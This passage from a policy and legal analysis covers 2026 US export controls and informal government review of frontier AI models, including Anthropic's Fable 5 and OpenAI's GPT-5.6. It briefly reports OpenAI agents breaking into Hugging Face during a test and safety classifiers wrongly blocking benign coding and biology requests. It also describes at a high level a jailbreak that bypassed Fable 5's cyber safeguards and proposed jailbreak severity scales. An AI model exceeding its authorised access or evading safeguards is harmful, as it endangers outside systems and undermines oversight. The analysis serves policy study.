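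This argument conflicts with the theory that a model's answers are exports. The government could best show that something left the country by describing each answer as information sent to a foreign person, but it could best defend itself against a free-speech claim by describing the model as a machine that foreigners were no longer allowed to operate. A challenger could use either description against the government.

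Mark and Scher regard limits on access to a hosted model as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if the procedure protects the people it restricts. They think courts would uphold a well-designed approval system. The June letter had few of the protections the judges wanted in *Bernstein*, since it applied until further notice, came under a rule with a presumption of denial, and left little room for judicial review.

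### The rule of November 2026

BIS addressed remote access again in November, this time in a published rule about chips. Earlier rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but did not clearly stop them from renting computing power in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, saying it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

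The new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

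Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company. The total is 7.9 million units, below the threshold. If it rents another 300 to a second Chinese company, the total reaches 12.7 million and the licence requirement applies. It applies even if the chips arrived years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the data centre's owner or operator may then need the authorisation.

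This is a firmer basis for controlling remote use than the June letter had. A chip in Malaysia is a physical item that someone exported, and the EAR already defined a change of end use as a transfer, so the rule does not have to treat the Chinese customer's use of the chip as an export. With Fable 5, no such item had gone abroad to the customer.

Lawyers still doubt parts of the rule. WilmerHale considers it a significant exception to the old cloud guidance and sees no clear authority in ECRA for regulating the computing service itself. BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that companies had failed to notice for three years. As in June, officials read existing wording as giving them broader power than most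 of the industry thought it did.

The rule can affect hosted models indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites BIS's explanation that computing power counts as being "for" a Chinese company when it is sold to someone else who trains models for that company or provides models to it. A Singaporean developer that serves Chinese customers from rented chips could therefore bring its data centre under the rule, but an American developer using chips in Virginia would not, since section 744.24 concerns chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries.

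### What remained after BIS removed entry 4E091

The November rule also deleted entry 4E091, the 2025 control on the weights of models trained above a compute threshold. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the entry but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. Some commentators thought it was already gone, including Harvard Law Review, which said Lutnick could not use it against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had been rescinded in May 2025. The entry would have been of little use in June 2026 anyway, because it covered weights and not hosted access.

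Now that BIS has deleted the entry, no published control specifically mentions model weights. An American developer can send the weights of its best closed model to a customer in Germany without a licence, unless a control on the user or the use applies. BIS also deleted the provision that extended its authority to weights trained abroad on American chips. And it removed the regulation's clearest support for classifying weights as technology, which makes it harder to argue that showing them to a foreign employee is a deemed export.

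The letters remain, because section 744.22(b) does not depend on an entry in the control list. The November rule added another is-informed clause, for items at risk of use in the restricted data centres. BIS could use the military-intelligence clause to restrict the German customer's weights the next day, and its legal case would be much stronger than it was for Fable 5, because the developer would be sending a file abroad. BIS deleted the exemptions for allied countries and for models no better than published ones along with the entry, so they would not limit such a letter.

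## 26 to 30 June 2026: the terms on which the controls were lifted

Anthropic spent two weeks negotiating the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, led the talks for the company, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). An unnamed source told WIRED that the Commerce Department was willing to let Fable 5 return, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. Officials did not say publicly what would count as resolving them. The best evidence of what they accepted is two letters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Brown on 26 and 30 June.

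### Mythos 5 returns to a list of partners

The first letter covered Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos.

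Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", that his department had evaluated the diversion risks, and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He did not describe the safeguards. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) also found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the officials.

Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), so Fable 5 stayed offline.

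This order of release is hard to explain by the models' capability or Amazon's jailbreak alone, because Mythos 5 users could use its hacking skills without a jailbreak. Officials could control who used Mythos 5, and they had already objected to a South Korean partner with suspected links to China. The exemption also shows that they were judging organisations more than individuals, since a British engineer at a listed American company could use the model again, but a British company still needed a licence.

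### The end of the licence requirement

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back online worldwide the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that he relied on an updated BIS evaluation of the diversion risk and on commitments from Anthropic. BIS does not appear to have published the evaluation. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's note on the letter, lists the commitments as follows:

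- to proactively detect and address security risks;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The word "approve" is striking because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory permit for releasing a model.

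The department reserved the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also undisclosed. It is doubtful whether a broken promise would be enough by itself to justify a new licence requirement, because the military-intelligence rule requires an unacceptable risk of diversion. Officials could argue that hiding malicious activity from them increases that risk, but the argument would be weaker if Anthropic had merely been slow to help draft a standard.

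Neither the reported commitments nor Anthropic's announcement includes a check on users' nationality. Lutnick had named foreign military intelligence as the danger in his letter of 12 June, yet from 1 July people almost anywhere could use Fable 5 again. If officials were still worried about such users, they must have decided that the safeguards would stop those users from getting much out of the model. Officials therefore seem to have considered who would use Mythos 5 when they cleared it, but to have relied on limits to what users could make the model do when they cleared Fable 5.

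The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to its other American and international partners. The law no longer required this coordination, at least under the two letters.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

The only technical change Anthropic described was a new safety classifier for Fable 5, trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide some information, but the company says this is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

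The classifier works within the safety margin that Anthropic had set at launch. Requests range from fixing a bug to writing ransomware, and Anthropic starts blocking well before they become dangerous. A jailbreak that weakens the classifier slightly will therefore unlock only requests that are probably harmless. An attacker needs a much stronger jailbreak to unlock dangerous ones.

In a fuller account published a few days later, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups:

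| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

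Most of what Amazon found belongs in the third group if other models could find the same flaws. The exploit demonstration is harder to place. Anthropic said the bypass involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but its own list puts exploit development in the second group. Code that exploits a well-known flaw may do little harm, but on a plain reading of the list, the bypass got slightly past the margin.

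Fable 5 still passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as it did at launch, and notifies the user. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so someone who tries Amazon's technique now may get much the same result from it, unless its own safeguards block the request. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the fix took very little away from attackers. Its main value would be to show that Anthropic could close a reported gap quickly and to protect against stronger uses of the same technique.

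Anthropic did not publish the number of test cases behind the 99% figure or how much testers varied the wording. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker may be able to reuse wording that gets through, though Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and could notice.

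Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards to Limit Offensive AI* (Bansal) gives a fallback rate of under 5% at launch, but Anthropic's announcement has no comparable figure for the new version. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how Fable 5's classifier stopped the writer while he was looking for research on jailbreaks and sent him to Opus 4.8.

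*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users also complained about blocked questions in basic biology. These complaints are weak evidence about the new classifier, since Fable 5 already had a separate one for biology. In a later post about the biology classifier, Anthropic said that starting with very broad blocking had let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise version. The company seems to have made a similar choice in June, accepting more mistaken refusals to get Fable 5 back online.

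### CAISI's verdict, as Anthropic reports it

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the verdict to Anthropic, but some later accounts make it sound more independent than it is. Resilient Cyber, for example, writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that it had.

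The agency's researchers probably did say something close to this, because Anthropic would take a considerable risk by misreporting a government agency's view during a dispute with that government. But without a report, outsiders can't tell how long the researchers tested, what they tried, or whether "extraordinarily strong" compares Fable 5 with other models or with what a hostile intelligence service could do.

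Fable 5's safeguards could be the strongest on any model and still fail against a skilled team. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that Anthropic wrote in Fable 5's model card that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, autonomous tasks within days. The institute had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

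The verdict also does little to explain the timing of the release. If CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too, that was an equally good reason to lift the control on 13 June. They may not have reached that opinion until later, or officials may have wanted the specific bypass closed whatever CAISI thought of the safeguards as a whole.

### What Anthropic promised

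Anthropic's announcement sets out four commitments in more detail than the reported text of Lutnick's letter. The company says they combine existing work with new proposals but does not specify which parts are new. The division below between existing and new work is inferred from its earlier statements, including *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

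| Commitment | Already under way | Apparently new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government access before release | CAISI tested models at several stages of development; officials tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Expanded access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to work alongside the testers |
| Sharing information about safeguards | Publishing reports on threats | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, threat reports before publication, and a part in the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 |
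| Joint research | Nearly two years of collaboration on testing | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power |
| A common industry standard | Talks with the White House on rating security flaws | A promise to contribute tests and tools that the government can apply to other developers |

The first commitment is the least new, although it most resembles a release procedure. It covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not specify a minimum period for the government's tests. The second commitment may matter more in practice. Officials had heard about the June jailbreak from Amazon, but Anthropic should now report such findings to them itself and let them test the fix.

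The public text sets no deadline or measurable target for any of the four. This gives Anthropic room to adapt, but also lets officials decide that the company has fallen short.

### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

On 12 June officials and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. During the talks they began developing one, which would also guide decisions about when the government should intervene, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). Possible benchmarks included how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities this exposed, and the real-world consequences (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff to building a shared*, 2026).

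On 30 June Anthropic published a proposal of its own, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
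- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

The fuller draft, which Anthropic published within days, combines the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise, assessors add the scores. They may raise the resulting level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. Anthropic called this an early draft and does not appear to have published a later version.

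Because capability gain depends on what else is available, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but the same result today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that removes a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks would be rated CJS-4, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

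No public source gives an official score for Amazon's bypass. The following scores are only an illustration based on public facts.

| Criterion | Public evidence | Illustrative score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Other models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested wrote the same exploit demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique found several flaws, but only catalogued or planted ones | Low |
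| Ease of weaponisation | The model wrote one demonstration; nobody has published how much prompting this took | Unknown |
| Discoverability | An expert team found the technique within about two days and reported it privately | 0 or low |

On this evidence, the assessment stops at the first row with a rating of CJS-0, the lowest category on Anthropic's draft scale. The government had caused two models to go offline over this finding.

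But Anthropic wrote the scale after the event and gave decisive weight to the criterion on which its own tests had already favoured it. A sceptical official could accept the scale and still dispute the first score, because nobody has published results for the technique on harder targets. If the technique worked on those too, the scores for capability gain and breadth would probably rise. A scale can't replace that test, but if both sides had had one on 12 June, they would have known that they needed results on harder targets.

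In setting the baseline for capability gain, officials would also have to decide whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. If it does, a technique that works on every leading model might score zero for capability gain on each, even if it had made all of them dangerous at once.

CNAS had proposed its own criteria for scoring jailbreaks on 26 June, before Anthropic published its scale. Three of them, "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion", roughly match Anthropic's, but CNAS also included "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended autonomous task. Depth is useful for assessing hacking risks because a technique that gets one forbidden answer and then fails is less dangerous than one that works throughout an attack. CNAS also wanted the response to match the score, from a simple patch to identity checks or, in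 the worst cases, a public shutdown.

Resilient Cyber argues that Anthropic's proposed jailbreak scale could mislead in the same way as the system it is modelled on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations often used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system matters. Similarly, breaking a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than breaking a model that can operate a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. The article also questions whether companies should maintain a scale that rates their own models, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. The article's author helped to found OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, so he has a stake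 in that recommendation.

### Capability, safeguard or relationship

The underlying model was apparently the same on 1 July as on 12 June, since Anthropic reported changes to the safeguards around Fable 5 but none to the model itself. So officials who had restricted it partly because it was at "Mythos level" let the public use it again at that level. Whatever they thought earlier, by the end of June they can't have considered that capability alone a sufficient reason to keep a model from the public.

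The safeguard did change, which supports the simplest reading, that officials wanted the bypass fixed and lifted the control once Anthropic had fixed it. Presidential adviser David Sacks had described the original demand that way, and it matches what WIRED's source expected in mid-June. If that was the test, though, it is hard to apply consistently. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. People will keep finding bypasses, and officials cannot sensibly suspend a model for two weeks each time. The fix also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 returned first.

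There is at least as much evidence that Anthropic's relationship with the government had changed. Lutnick based the 30 June letter partly on promises about future conduct, which depend on the company rather than on a classifier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the talks, and people familiar with them told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction. Lutnick had sent the 12 June letter to Amodei but sent the later ones to Brown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another shutdown.

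A better relationship can also improve security. If officials see a model early and hear about jailbreaks from its developer, they have less reason to act on a phone call from someone who is worried. On this reading, officials may have cared about more than deference, but another company still could not have met the same terms through engineering alone.

Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision to lift the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions industry criticism and fears that foreign rivals would gain ground during the freeze, but attributes this analysis to other outlets, not to officials. The government's worry about its own unprepared systems is an even weaker explanation, because defenders on the approved list had regained access to Mythos 5 only four days before Lutnick cleared Fable 5.

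Officials probably required the fix before they would release Fable 5, and the commitments probably persuaded them to accept it even though it could not rule out another jailbreak. Under the 30 June terms, they could also cite a breakdown in cooperation as grounds for a new control, even if the classifier was still blocking Amazon's technique.

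## June to December 2026: GPT-5.6 and the unpublished review framework

Within two weeks of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. There is no sign that officials used export controls or any other legal power. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to begin with a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed.

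### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for some time. A source told Axios that the company started working with them on the release before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

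OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions, of which Sol was the most capable. The launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), announced a "limited preview" for a few trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

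It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the list of partners. The launch post says only that OpenAI had told the government who was taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, although OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. The difference may be small in practice, because a company waiting for officials to finish testing its model is unlikely to sign up a customer they have just objected to.

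The source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the cyber threshold in its own safety rules. Officials have not published any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they tested how similar the model was to Mythos or relied on OpenAI's briefings.

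The wait ended on 7 July. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light after more meetings and after tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. In the same article, a White House official rejected this description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

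Reuters could not immediately verify Axios's report that the US had approved a broad rollout of GPT-5.6 (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). But OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). The official and the company may be describing the same conversation. Officials could have told OpenAI that they had no further objections, which is not a legal permit but is what the company was waiting to hear.

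OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not name any. Because the changes are unknown, it is hard to judge whether the delay made the model safer. Some of the delay may have made little difference to OpenAI, since it had already planned two more weeks of human testing before the public launch.

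The two June cases were similar in outcome but very different in form.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Instrument | Licence requirement, backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Who could use the model in the meantime | At first nobody; later over 100 US institutions, for Mythos 5 only | A small group of trusted partners |
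| How long the restriction lasted | 18 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Letters from the Commerce Secretary | A "green light", which the White House denied giving |

### Did the June letter cause OpenAI to agree?

When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 preview, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and nobody had announced when it would return. Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, had spoken to Altman about GPT-5.6 two days before the launch. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement but accepted it.

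Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, infers in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the letter caused OpenAI to accept. He is certain that OpenAI "took note" of what had happened to Anthropic. It surely did, but it could still have accepted for other reasons.

OpenAI had several other reasons. Its talks with officials began before the letter. The executive order of 2 June had already described a stage in which trusted partners get a model first, and OpenAI presented its preview as a stopgap until agencies had built that process. OpenAI's launch post also justified a phased release on safety grounds, since benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. The safety reason probably explains less than the others, because Altman called the limited preview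 "bad news" in a post on X that Conner quotes, and wrote that OpenAI had been planning open access.

OpenAI's main explanation was that the preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company evidently believed that refusing would make a wide release slower or less certain. It might have feared a letter like Anthropic's, or simply losing goodwill with a government that is also a customer.

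In April, before the letter, the White House objected to wider access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept talking and eventually added more organisations than it had first planned. OpenAI received a request two weeks after the letter and complied within days. Two cases at different companies can't prove much, and Anthropic says it had worked closely with the government before its expansion. Still, the contrast suggests that the letter made refusal riskier, even if it was not why officials made the request.

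### What is known about the review framework

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had completed the review framework by the executive order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three sources, reported that there was no plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would get the details.

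Reporters have nonetheless established some of the contents, mostly from unnamed people in the industry.

| Subject | Known or reported | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability; the director of the NSA decides | The threshold |
| Reviewers | Various administration officials, not a single agency | Which officials, and who decides if they disagree |
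| Security | High-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them | Who inspects the logs |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | The partners' names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Incidents | No process for public reports of harm caused by unreleased models | Whether companies must report privately |

The rows on reviewers and security come from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Dividing the review among several officials could prevent one agency from blocking a model for narrow reasons, but it could also leave a developer unsure whose objection counts. Lutnick faced similar uncertainty within the government in June, when he wanted to know whether all the relevant parts of the government had approved GPT-5.6.

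The framework has no process for incidents, which became a public issue after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) describes the omission as a significant gap, since a model can cause damage before its release. A review that starts 30 days before release to partners may come too late to prevent such damage.

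Very few people have read the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft and that companies sent back objections. On 4 August officials presented the finished version to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune). They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room have been relying largely on memory. According to Semafor, however, the leading developers had not seen the details before that meeting. Both accounts can be accurate if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

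Fortune (2026) reported two days later that those present had agreed to the arrangement, but a source said that only a handful of companies had been there. A smaller developer that was not there but has a strong model would have to decide whether to join the process without knowing its terms or whether they cover its model. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, so press coverage of GPT-5.6 may be the best guide available to such a company.

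The White House could ease this problem without revealing classified information. Constantin reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Hiding hacking tasks from attackers makes sense, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a timetable, a list of the offices involved or a rule for settling disagreements. It is even stranger to keep the document from the companies that must follow it. If OpenAI remembers a deadline as 14 days and an official remembers it as 30, neither side has a text to check except the company's notes, which may not be reliable.

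CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer in the process may also share its model with foreign governments.

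### The argument that this is licensing

A licence is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. OpenAI needed no licence for GPT-5.6 and would have broken no known rule by releasing the model to everyone on 26 June. Several critics argue that developers still need permission in practice, because the consequences of refusing the government have become too severe.

They come from different political camps. When the President signed the executive order, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argued that its voluntary testing would really be an involuntary licensing regime. On the day of OpenAI's launch, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar view three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). He wrote that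 the news about GPT-5.6 had answered the big question of whether the government was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry. Conner gave the fullest version of the argument in August.

Officials could credibly threaten to restrict a model because they had already taken two offline within hours, and the company that owned them could not prevent it in time. The threat would hold even if the letter were unlawful, because a developer would have to challenge it in court while its product was unavailable. For Anthropic the threat is explicit, since the department kept the right to restore the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Other developers received no such terms and have to guess.

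The critics also need to show that officials influence when models come out, and the evidence for this is strong. Nobody disputes that OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request, and the company waited for what it called a green light before widening the release. The government also had a say in who got the model first. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that this makes participating in the process a competitive advantage, since a developer outside it cannot offer its customers a place among the trusted partners.

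The third premise is that there is no published test. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The framework may have answered that question for the few companies that have seen it, but not for anyone else. Secrecy makes the arrangement easier to abuse, but unlike the other two premises, it doesn't help show that the arrangement is a licence. A government can license something under clear published criteria, as it does with drivers. Conner's example of abuse is that officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down its Democratic counterpart. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the current arrangement.

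Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. That phrase fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because officials seem to have got the result with GPT-5.6 without using any legal power.

### The replies

The administration official who disputed the "green light" replied that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But the order does not affect other laws, and the June letter was based on one of them. The disclaimer still gives developers some protection, because declining to take part in the framework is not an offence and the government would need other legal grounds to punish them.

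Another reply is that the companies consented. OpenAI described its staged release as voluntary, and the firms at the August meeting accepted the framework. They may well see advantages in it. Altman told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly. Reddy cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that American developers will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", which is a real reason to agree but also involves a threat.

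Whether developers consent freely depends on what happens to those that refuse. If a developer declined a request, released its model and heard nothing more, the licensing argument would be much weaker. No leading developer is known to have tried this. Reddy considers whether the framework could become irrelevant because nothing forces developers to come forward, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

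The delays were also short. Altman had told employees he wanted a wide release of GPT-5.6 a "couple of weeks" after the preview, and the model reached the public at about that time. The short delays are good evidence that the burden has been tolerable so far, but they have little bearing on whether developers need permission, because permission can be required even if it is granted within 13 days. Even a 13-day wait can matter in this market. Neil Chilson counted six model releases in three months, or about one every 15 days, so a rival could easily launch during the wait.

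Finally, there is no known second letter. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2 December 2026) mentions only the two restrictions from June and notes that informal negotiations ended both within weeks. If the government had set up a licensing system, one might expect it to have used such a letter, its main tool, more than once in six months.

This reply has two problems. First, BIS does not publish its letters, so one that stopped a model before launch could stay secret as long as the developer didn't disclose it. A letter that took a popular model offline would be much harder to hide, and the absence of any such report through early December is fairly good evidence that BIS sent none. Second, a successful threat also produces no letters, because officials have no reason to write if every developer does what they ask. The lack of a second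 letter is therefore consistent with both the critics' account and the White House's, and only a refusal by a developer would show which is right.

### How a letter to one company becomes a precedent

The letter of 12 June bound only Anthropic, and the department has withdrawn it. Unlike a court, which must follow precedent or explain why it has not, BIS could treat the next company with the same capability quite differently without giving a reason. The letter influences other developers only through what they expect the government to do.

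A rough calculation shows how strong that influence can be. Suppose a day of forced shutdown costs a developer k times as much as a day of staged release. Take the lengths of the two June cases, 18 days for a shutdown and 13 for a staged release. If p is the chance that refusing a request leads to a shutdown, then complying is cheaper when

p > 13 / (18k)

If a day of shutdown costs the developer as much as a day of staged release (k = 1), it should comply only if it thinks a shutdown is more than 72% likely. But k is probably well above 1, because a shutdown cuts off existing customers and earns nothing, while a staged release still brings in some partners. If k is 3, the threshold falls to 24%. It falls further if the developer fears a longer shutdown, and on 26 June OpenAI could not have known that Fable 5 would be back within a week. A company could therefore think a letter was unlikely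 and still reasonably do as officials asked.

These expectations can weaken or strengthen quickly. If one developer refused without consequence, p would fall for all the others. Officials presumably understand this, so they might be tempted to respond harshly to the first refusal even if the model itself worried them little. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call governing this way "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

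The GPT-5.6 case gave developers an example of how to avoid trouble, which the letter had not. They could now see that they should brief officials early, offer them a list of first customers, send engineers to Washington and expect to wait about two weeks. They still could not tell what would satisfy the testers, because neither side disclosed the changes OpenAI had made. BIS deleted entry 4E091 in November, leaving no published control on AI models' weights to consult, so the two June cases remain the most useful public evidence of what officials want.

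### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

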